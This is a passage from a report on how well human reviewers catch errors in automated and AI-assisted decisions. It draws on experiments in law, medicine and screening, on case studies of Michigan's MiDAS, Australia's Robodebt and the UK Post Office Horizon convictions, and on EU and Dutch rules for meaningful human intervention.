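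Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment without AI. They found that 4 per cent had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and another 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. Of 92 cases drawn from all requests for default judgment, six had defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds in the audit.

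The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases alone or with an AI assistant. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, advised whether each of seven requirements was met and quoted the passages it relied on. Students had up to ten minutes per case. The defects in the cases were real, not planted. In each group, 11 of the 204 reviews compared were of a case that the court should have rejected.

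| | Students alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that should be rejected | 11 | 11 |
| Detected | 8 (73%) | 9 (82%) |
| Valid cases wrongly rejected | 35 of 193 (18%) | 18 of 193 (9%) |
| Share of rejections that were wrong | 81% | 67% |
| Error rate above which review reduces mistakes | 20% | 10% |

The counts and the last two rows are calculated from the published percentages, and the last row uses the formula from section 2. Detection improved by only one case, which means little. The fall in wrong rejections is more substantial. The assistant also helped students notice when a company had asked for too much money. They noticed this in 17 of 18 cases with the assistant and in 11 of 18 without it.

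Only about 5 per cent of the cases should have been rejected, well below the threshold for either group. If every mistake counts equally, review by either group would have made the overall results worse. A court might still accept that, because a company wrongly denied a default judgment is usually better able to respond than a person who wrongly loses part of her wages.

Students with the assistant were about 26 per cent faster on the average requirement and caught most of its wrong recommendations. They also followed some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone had got right. The quotations probably helped, since checking a cited line takes less time than searching a file that averages 55 pages.

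The correct answers in this study depend partly on judgment. Three research assistants reviewed each case, and the majority's answer counted as correct. Pairs of them agreed 88 per cent of the time on whether the company had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time.

### Wrong advice given to experts

*EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts recognised 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of the errors that were two points off and 55 per cent of those that were four points off. Ratings of teaching matter less than a prison sentence or a disability award, but as in many reviews, the task requires judgment and the wrong answers look plausible.

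Medical studies show that wrong advice can make experts less accurate than they would be alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their diagnoses, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

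Inexperienced reviewers may benefit most from AI but also be harmed most by its errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less-experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions took away much of that improvement.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors were blindly copying the chatbot. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. However, doctors who ignored the chatbot altogether would have produced the same result, and the comparison does not measure how many wrong assessments doctors would have caught.

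### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One way to reduce automation bias is to make reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. Green considered this promising, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) describes the results of experiments with it as mixed.

People who decide before seeing advice can still follow it when it is wrong. *What Is Human in Judgment?* tested cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public on an identification task, showing them AI advice only after they had answered. It found automation bias rates of 3.9 per cent in one group and 9.0 per cent in the other. Measuring how much deciding first helps would require a comparison with people who saw the advice before answering.

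*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that kept the radiologists' judgments separate from the AI's. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI result. If the AI score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had marked it. This method found more cancers than ordinary reading by two radiologists.

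A benefits agency could copy the arrangement by having a reviewer decide each case from the file and sending a second official only the cases where she and the software disagree. The reviewer would have to do the whole job herself, so the agency would save little of her time. She would also agree with the software whenever both relied on the same wrong wage record.

### When errors are rare

An experiment with many planted errors can make review look much more useful than it would be in an office where errors are rare. Suppose reviewers of automated decisions performed as well as the experts who checked the teaching ratings, catching 44 per cent of errors and objecting to 10 per cent of correct outputs. If 200 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, they would catch 88 and wrongly change 80. If only 20 were wrong, they would catch about nine and wrongly change 98.

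This calculation assumes that reviewers are equally careful in both situations, which is doubtful. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that if checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, a full check is worthwhile only when more than 4.5 per cent of drafts are wrong. The paper tested this idea on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, not on people. When the researchers truthfully told the reviewer the error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, although not exactly as their model predicted.

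After a hundred correct decisions, reviewers working through a queue see less reason to check the next one. An agency that improves its software may therefore find that reviewers catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Agencies could counter this by adding files with known errors to the ordinary work. This would also let them measure the detection rate, as long as reviewers could not recognise the test files.

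### Time per case

The Los Angeles court gives its reviewers far less time per case than the 14.1 minutes spent by the research assistants who set the correct answers. With up to 30,000 requests a year, review would take up to 2,000 hours at four minutes per case and up to about 7,000 hours at 14.1 minutes.

Students with a ten-minute limit caught 73 per cent of the cases that the court should have rejected, while the court had caught none of the six in its sample. The students probably did better partly because they had more time, but they also had a checklist that court staff do not use. Worledge and colleagues point out that the checklist alone may have improved their accuracy.

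*Counting the Bandages* varied how many figures an AI reviewer could look up. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped most because the reviewer chose a suspicious line more often than chance would. If people behave similarly, a short check of many files could find more errors than a full check of a few, but a test of an AI on financial statements is not enough evidence to assume so.

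Any staffing plan also has to account for poor detection, because reviewers spend time on a case even when they miss the error. In a simulation of food benefits, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) found that 27 US jurisdictions would reach their accuracy target if reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged, and 24 would if reviewers corrected 60 per cent of them.

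### When reviewers know what the machine does not

The best-known evidence against Green's conclusion comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores the risk in each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child having to leave home is high enough, the program flags the case, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

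A software fault later caused some database queries to return zeros, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had done. No one could have run this as an experiment, because that would have meant deliberately giving workers wrong information about children at risk.

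Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. Among the families investigated, social workers offered services to more than half in the first group and 15 per cent in the second. The extra investigations therefore seem to have been justified.

Workers were less successful at catching errors when the program overstated the risk. They investigated 57 per cent of the cases it flagged by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all the cases it flagged.

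In their 2022 reanalysis, Fogliato and colleagues again found strong evidence that workers had avoided missing children at risk. They also found weak evidence of automation bias in cases where the program showed a mistaken flag, but there were only 41 of these. The fault did not occur at random, so families with understated scores may have differed from others in ways the workers could see. Many of the scoring errors were small. The reanalysis counted an output as wrong if the program had used wrong data, but a correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction.

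The workers' advantage was probably that they had the details from the call and could look up the correct records in the county's system. Many had also done the job before the program existed, and new recruits might rely on the program more. Its scores came without explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the data behind a score might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

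Reviewers may also ignore some scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that staff disregarded scores in the middle of the range. This may limit the harm from wrong scores in that range, but it also limits the benefit of correct ones.

The Allegheny study suggests that a reviewer of penalty letters should have the original wage records and be able to telephone the claimant. A reviewer who sees only the mismatch the software reported cannot tell whether it is real.

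### A risk score as the trigger: the Swedish MASAI trial

The experiments so far test how well people review what they are given, whereas the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a rule for choosing which scans get a second look. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to AI-supported reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

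In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10. A radiologist therefore read every scan, and the score determined only whether a second one did too. If the readers miss a woman's cancer, she gets a letter saying she is clear, so she has no reason to complain.

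The AI method reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. If workload means the number of readings, about one scan in eight still had a second reader. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the detection figures in the first row below. The rest come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and RACGP's *AI-supported breast screening*.

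| | AI-supported reading | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The evidence on detection grew stronger as the trial went on. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, the cancer detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The later analysis found 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group.

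The researchers also counted interval cancers, because finding more cancers does not prove that readers miss fewer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The rate was 12 per cent lower in the AI group, but the plausible range runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial was designed to show that the AI method was not worse than the standard one by more than a set margin, and it did. Kohli (2026), in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, goes too far in reporting that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12 per cent.

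The AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds, including 75 invasive ones compared with 89 in the other group. The share of cancers found at screening rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, which was statistically significant. That share is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the rise came from additional findings. The expert panel considers these a real benefit because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds are needed to show how many would otherwise have caused harm.

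The software in the trial also did two things at once. It chose which scans got a second reader, and it gave the radiologists advice as they read. The extra cancers detected may be due more to that advice than to how it selected scans, and comparing the two groups cannot separate the effects. The results do support using both together, which required far fewer readings without a detectable increase in missed cancers.

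In a study of Norwegian scans, the software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening but to only 45.0 per cent of the interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5 per cent and left the second almost unchanged, at 44.5 per cent. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the interval cancers would therefore have had only one reader. Some were probably invisible at the time, so a second reader would not have found them all. A second reading of a random sample of low-scoring scans would show how many the first reader could have caught.

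### What benefit and legal decisions lack

A missed cancer is usually discovered eventually, when it grows and a doctor diagnoses it, and researchers can then trace it back to the scan. When a claimant pays a penalty she did not owe, the error does not surface this way, because her payment looks the same as one that was owed. An agency can check for such errors by having an expert panel decide a random sample of files again, but this is expensive, and even careful reviewers disagree about some files, as they did in Los Angeles.

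Radiologists are specialists who read hundreds of images a week, and they still make mistakes when the software gives them a wrong result. An official who reviews benefit decisions between other duties has much less practice. She also seldom learns which of her past approvals were wrong, so experience may not make her better at the task.

Screening's second advantage is that women with suspected cancer have further tests, which rule out most false alarms before anyone is treated. For every 1,000 women in the AI group, readers found 6.4 cancers and wrongly suspected cancer in about 15 other women. A reviewer's decision to cancel an award or a penalty often takes effect without another check. Agencies could treat a reversal as provisional until a second official confirms it, at least when it would leave the person worse off. The students in Los Angeles who had AI help rejected 27 cases, 18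 of them wrongly, so a second official would have had to read only 27 of the 204 files.

A second reader who sees only a benefit file may reasonably approve a wrong decision, because the file may contain another person's wages or lack the letter that would have proved the claim. Two radiologists, by contrast, both look at an image of the patient's own body. More expertise will not solve the problem with benefit files, and even specialist reviewers made little difference in the veterans' experiment in section 5.

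## Case reports: automated decisions re-examined in bulk

From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer system at Michigan's unemployment agency issued tens of thousands of fraud findings, and very few of the accused appealed. The agency later reviewed the penalties that nobody had contested. Agencies rarely do this with automated decisions, so the results offer unusual evidence about uncontested ones. Australia and Britain instead cancelled whole categories of decisions without examining each one. The Michigan and Australian decisions were largely automated, while the British ones were prosecutions brought by people who relied on computer evidence.

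### A fraud finding in Michigan

Khadija Cole collected unemployment benefits in Michigan from March to June 2014 and chose to receive her correspondence online. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit over the state's automated unemployment system, describes her case. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claimants' reports with their employers' and found a mismatch in Cole's earnings over 13 weeks. On 12 February 2015, more than seven months after her benefits had ended, it posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She did not reply. Two weeks later MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud, and the case went from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds.

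The mismatch may not have been real. According to the agency's notice, Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in every one of the 13 weeks, which suggests the figure was an average, not a record of her weekly pay. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* explains the method using the case of another claimant, Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off in February. The agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he had no job.

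MiDAS calculated that the agency had overpaid Cole by $362 a week, $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824. Cole says she received no email, questionnaire or notice, and first heard of the debt from a letter around the summer of 2016. Her 30 days to appeal had run out more than a year earlier. She filed for bankruptcy that October and later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency, so her case does not show that the accusation was false. But MiDAS had made the fraud finding because she did not answer, before anyone had established whether she had lied.

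The ruling describes a seizure of wages from Kristen Mendyk but reports none from Cole. Mendyk had chosen to receive letters by post and had since moved. MiDAS sent its questionnaire and findings to her old address, and from May 2014 it took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Several letters came back as undeliverable, but the agency did nothing to find out whether she knew about the accusation. Mendyk conceded that she should have kept her address up to date. She too admitted fraud in a settlement, although she maintained in the lawsuit that she had reported the wrong wages by mistake.

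### Where the notice failed

In an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the questionnaire did not include the agency's reasons for suspecting the people who received it. They had ten days to reply, and the questionnaire omitted the previous form's warning that not replying would lead to a fraud finding. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to assess, yet certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose.

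After a finding, MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. Neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had acted deliberately. The main notice gave the 30-day appeal deadline but did not mention that people could appeal late for a good reason. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later held that the forms did not adequately inform people that the agency was accusing them of fraud, but it left open how much this had mattered to each plaintiff.

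Calling the agency seldom helped. According to Undark, the state auditor found that about 90 per cent of the more than 260,000 calls to the agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of his alleged fraud only when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. When he finally reached someone at the agency, they told him he had missed the deadline. A law clinic later took his case and a judge dismissed the charge, but by then he had declared bankruptcy and gone without some of his diabetes treatment.

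### 62,784 penalties that nobody had appealed

Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the agency's full review of 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed.

| How the agency reached the original finding | Penalties reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
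|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Begun by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed penalties | 62,784 | 70% |

The reversals totalled 43,928, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Appeals had resolved another 4,955 fraud cases, only about 7 per cent of all the cases from the period. The state's auditor general found that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016).

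If 7 per cent of people contest and 92 per cent of them succeed, the formula in section 2 puts the error rate anywhere between 7 and 99 per cent. The review provided an actual count. In the Medicare Advantage sample in section 6, roughly one unappealed denial in nine was wrong, so the absence of an appeal was at least some evidence that the insurer had been right. In Michigan, the agency itself could not defend seven in ten of the uncontested findings.

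### Why 93 per cent became the famous figure

The 93 per cent error rate that many accounts give for MiDAS comes from the first part of the state's review, which ended in November 2016 and reversed 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). Michigan Public's *State review* reported at the time that the state had re-examined only some of the 53,633 cases flagged for fraud. But Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* (2024) applies the rate to more than 60,000 fraud findings, and Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* calls it the system's error rate.

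With more than 31,000 cases still unopened, the share of bad findings among all 53,633 could have been anywhere from 39 to 97 per cent. The first batch turned out to be worse than the rest. The computer had decided those cases alone, and if all of them are among the 40,195 automated findings in the final report, the agency reversed only about 74 per cent of the others. Nothing suggests that officials drew the first batch at random. Applying its 93 per cent to the whole pool of 62,784 would have overestimated the agency's eventual reversals by over 14,000.

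Reviewers may also have become less willing to reverse decisions. The US Department of Labor oversaw the first batch, but the agency does not mention such oversight of the second in its published accounts. The lower rate could therefore reflect sounder cases, stricter reviewers or both.

### What a reversal meant

A reversal withdrew the fraud accusation and the penalty, but often left in place the demand to repay the original benefits. The agency wrote that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In such a case, someone with a bill like Cole's would still owe $4,706 but not the $18,824 penalty.

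Nobody outside the agency seems to have checked this claim, which makes the agency's mistakes look smaller. Its midway report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals, all in cases handled by both staff and the computer. Averaged wages account for 72 per cent of them. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging as proof that someone had worked in a given week, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers were often hard to persuade. Some claimants who had hidden their earnings must have benefited, though others may never have been overpaid.

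Another 15 per cent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, and 7.5 per cent rested on information already in the file that had arrived after the original decision. In 5 per cent there had been no overpayment. Most of the reversals thus required reviewers to apply one corrected rule, which is quick, and fewer than a quarter depended on facts about the individual. This probably explains how the agency got through 22,427 cases in about seven months.

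### What the investigators may have added

The 22,589 cases include only those in which the agency went on to impose a penalty. Flagged claimants whom an investigator cleared do not appear in the figures, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent is not a reliable measure of the value of having a human involved. The same limitation applies to Undark's comparison of the 44 per cent with the first batch of automated findings, where the rate was more than twice as high.

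If the computer sent investigators the same mixture of cases that it decided alone, 85 of every 100 accusations they received were unfounded. For 44 per cent of the resulting penalties to be unfounded, investigators who upheld all 15 sound accusations would have had to reject about 73 of the 85 unfounded ones, or 86 per cent. But if only 44 per cent of the accusations sent to them were unfounded, they could have approved every one and produced the same result. The published rates are consistent with both scenarios, even assuming that the reviewers in 2017 made no mistakes.

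The second explanation has some support. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases agency staff had handled as also involving contact with the claimant. People who answer an agency's questions are less likely to be penalised merely for silence, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. It is also not always clear which group a case belongs to. An agency witness testified that a human examiner had decided Mendyk's case, although the computer's log showed that it was processed automatically in several seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

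Staff who decided cases themselves used the system's "logic trees", which classified a claimant who had not answered the questionnaire as having committed fraud. An investigator who followed these rules would therefore reach the same wrong answer as the system. The agency's consultants had proposed that an examiner review each finding the system recommended, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

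An investigator's involvement did not guarantee a sound decision, since 44 per cent of the penalties that staff had handled were later overturned. The problem may have continued after August 2015, when the agency began requiring trained staff to decide every fraud case. John Philo, a lawyer for some of the accused, told Michigan Public in 2016 that in dozens of hearings the official who had signed the finding admitted to seeing no basis for it. To measure what the investigators added, the agency would have had to send them a random sample of flagged cases and count the people they cleared.

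### Who did the review, and who was left out

The agency switched off its automatic fraud findings after staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. It did not reopen the old cases in large numbers. In April 2016 Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, wrote to the governor to demand a review of every finding. The state first answered that its law did not let it reopen cases more than a year old. Levin replied that, according to the US Department of Labor, the state could reopen older cases where it had broken federal rules. He also warned that Michigan could lose the federal money it received to run the programme.

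Employees of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency carried out both parts of the review. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that Levin then pressed the state to open the roughly 30,000 cases that the first part had left out. While the second part was under way, the agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) that it had settled a federal lawsuit over its fraud findings. The review ended in August 2017, about 16 months after Levin's letter and nearly four years after the first automated findings.

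Michigan's agency reversed most of the decisions it reviewed, although an agency reviewing itself might be expected to defend them, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals appeared to do in section 5. By the time of its review, Michigan's agency was under pressure from a federal regulator, a congressman and a court case to reverse the decisions, and it had new leaders who could blame the old system.

The review still missed some wrong decisions. Michelle Davison, whose notices had gone to an address she had left, won a late appeal in May 2017 after the agency had already reviewed her case. A review that starts without the person can also fail to reach them with its result. The agency posted Mendyk's new decision to her in October 2016, and that letter came back as undeliverable too.

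Comparatively few people were due money. In the cases that staff had handled, the agency owed a refund in 13 per cent of reversals. In many of the others, it had never collected the penalty. In August 2017 the agency put total refunds at $20.8 million. MIRS reports that Democrats in the state legislature objected that the agency had not explained this sum, and that the sum left out the late fees and court costs families had paid. In February 2019 the state was still looking for about 500 people who had not claimed their refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

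In March 2020 the director of a University of Michigan law clinic testified that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 of the people charged through MiDAS. Kohl, who has represented some of them, wrote in 2024 that the agency treated unappealed findings as final and was still taking some people's wages. These accounts and the state's account of a completed review could both be largely right, though they seem to conflict. The review left about 18,900 fraud findings in place, close to the director's figure, and many people whose findings it reversed still owed the overpayment.

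Even fewer people received compensation. The review had covered 49,910 people. Bridge Michigan reports that in January 2024, after a lawsuit that had lasted almost nine years, a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that the settlement covered only those whom the state had made to pay, or whose tax refunds it had intercepted, without giving them a chance to defend themselves.

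### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake with averages on a larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, the national benefits agency compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not explain a difference, the software spread the annual figure evenly across the year and calculated a debt. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would seem to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits.

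The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them paid back some A$751 million, according to the Federal Court's approval of a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021). The number who asked for a review is less certain than in Michigan, but evidently most people paid. A few who contested their debts won on grounds that applied to everyone. From March 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed his decisions nor applied them to other people.

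A lawsuit led to the wider correction. Deanna Amato sued after the agency took her tax refund, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish her debt. In May 2020 it announced that it would repay all debts calculated wholly or partly from averaged income, about 470,000 in total, worth A$721 million. People did not have to apply or prove anything, although those with outdated bank details had to supply new ones. The government later agreed to pay A$112 million in the class action and, in September 2025, a further A$475 million in compensation.

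Every debt in the category was reversed, so the reversal rate was 100 per cent by definition and does not show how many people had been overpaid. Some surely had been, and in Michigan they would still have owed the money. A person whose debt the agency had miscalculated by a method other than averaging was outside the category and still had to complain.

### The Post Office convictions

In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches after an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. These cases belong here because so many people accepted a computer's output as proof, although the convictions themselves were not automated decisions. Prosecutors brought the cases and courts convicted the defendants, often on a guilty plea.

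More than 900 people were convicted in cases linked to Horizon, including some brought by other prosecutors. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in the software could create false shortfalls, and in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021) the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions at once. Yet by January 2024 the courts had overturned fewer than 100. Many of the other people convicted had never appealed, some because they no longer trusted the courts or could not face another case. That month a television drama about the scandal caused a public outcry, and within days the government promised legislation.

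The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 took effect in May 2024. It quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for theft, fraud, false accounting and related offences allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 in the course of work at a post office that was using Horizon. Scotland passed its own law. Several hundred convictions were quashed without anyone applying or a judge reading any of the case files. The Act excluded people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected, leaving them worse off than people who had never appealed.

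Critics objected that the Act would also clear people who had stolen. The Court of Appeal had dismissed three of the 42 appeals in *Hamilton* because the prosecution's case had not depended on Horizon. Early in 2024 the head of the Post Office told the justice secretary that it would have to oppose well over 300 further appeals if people brought them. That estimate deserves some suspicion because the Post Office had prosecuted most of these people, but the success rate in *Hamilton* is no better guide to the convictions that nobody had appealed. Critics also raised a constitutional objection, that Parliament was overturning the verdicts of independent courts.

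Ministers accepted that some guilty people would go free, but argued that hearing each case would take years, that much of the evidence had gone, and that many innocent people would die or give up before a court reached them. As a safeguard, anyone claiming compensation, which starts at £600,000, must sign a statement that they did not commit the offence, and can be prosecuted if it is false. Ministers also insisted that the Act set no precedent.

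### When to cancel a whole category

The formula in section 2 gives a rough test for measures like these. Cancelling every decision catches all the wrong ones and reverses all the correct ones, so *d* and *f* both equal 1, and cancellation leaves fewer mistakes only if more than half of the decisions are wrong. If Michigan's own review was correct, cancelling all 40,195 fully automated findings would have removed about 34,200 unfounded findings and 6,000 sound ones. Cancelling the findings in cases that investigators had handled would have removed 9,900 unfounded findings and 12,700 sound ones.

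Criminal law traditionally treats punishing an innocent person as a worse mistake than letting a guilty one escape. If it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, quashing a whole category of convictions is justified once about 9 per cent of them are wrong. The government's reply to its critics is much stronger on that view, although neither ministers nor the Post Office had reviewed a random sample of the files to find out how many convictions were wrong. Australia and Britain also spared people from having to explain themselves again to the organisation that had wrongly accused them, which an individual review often requires.

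### Reviews that follow a scandal

All three countries corrected the decisions only after pressure from lawsuits, journalists or politicians. Suppose that 100 agencies use software to impose penalties, and that outsiders force a review only at the one where 70 per cent of penalties are unfounded. The published reversal rate will be around 70 per cent whether the other 99 agencies are wrong in 1 per cent of their decisions or in 30 per cent. Michigan's 85 per cent is therefore no guide to the error rate of an ordinary automated system, and neither is the complete reversal of the Robodebt debts or the Horizon convictions.

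The faults in these cases were also unusual in that a single bad rule or an unreliable accounting system had affected thousands of people in much the same way. The errors were therefore easy to find once someone looked, and could be corrected in bulk. An ordinary system may instead make scattered mistakes, such as misreading a document in one file and using an outdated address in another. No category would cover these mistakes, so a reviewer would have to find them one at a time.

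## Laws and proposals that require review of automated decisions

Scattered mistakes are hard to find unless somebody has a standing duty to look for them. Under existing laws, a review begins when the person affected asks for it, a random draw selects the case, the category or stakes of the decision require it, or a court acts on its own motion.

### Review on request: Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-known rule on automated decisions, and it relies mostly on complaints. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person,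 a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision, but nobody has to review the decision unless she asks.

The same article also indirectly leads organisations to involve people in many decisions that no one has contested. A decision is not "solely" automated if a human takes a meaningful part in it, so an organisation can avoid the restrictions by having an employee review every case. This gives it a reason to pay for only the minimum review that counts as meaningful.

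Under European regulators' guidelines, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a clerk's signature on the refusal may not count as meaningful oversight. That year the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating certain drivers. California's privacy regulations, which apply to businesses' automated decisions from January 2027, require the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

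*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the most practical account of what this requires. It advises that reviewers should be able to use information the algorithm lacks. For example, an algorithm may flag an unusually large amount as possible fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is protected. The draft also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

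The draft sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. It suggests counting how often reviewers overrule the algorithm, inserting misleading data to see whether they notice, and giving them some cases to decide without the algorithm. It also suggests adding randomly chosen people to the group the algorithm has selected for a closer look, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone in the group deserves suspicion. The draft describes itself as a tool and not a checklist, and it does not ask organisations to publish their override rates. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the regulator published its final guidance in July 2025.

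In Dutch tax enforcement, the use of automated risk selection can depend on this reviewer. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), accepted in its advice that an authority may let software choose whom to examine without a specific law, if it has dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then takes a meaningful part in deciding what follows. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government noted that the regulator had written these conditions for situations outside the Article 22 ban. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) repeated in a letter that significant consequences may follow only after meaningful human intervention. The tax authority, the Belastingdienst, acknowledged the regulator's concern that such intervention did not always take place, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate it.

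### A random draw: German income tax

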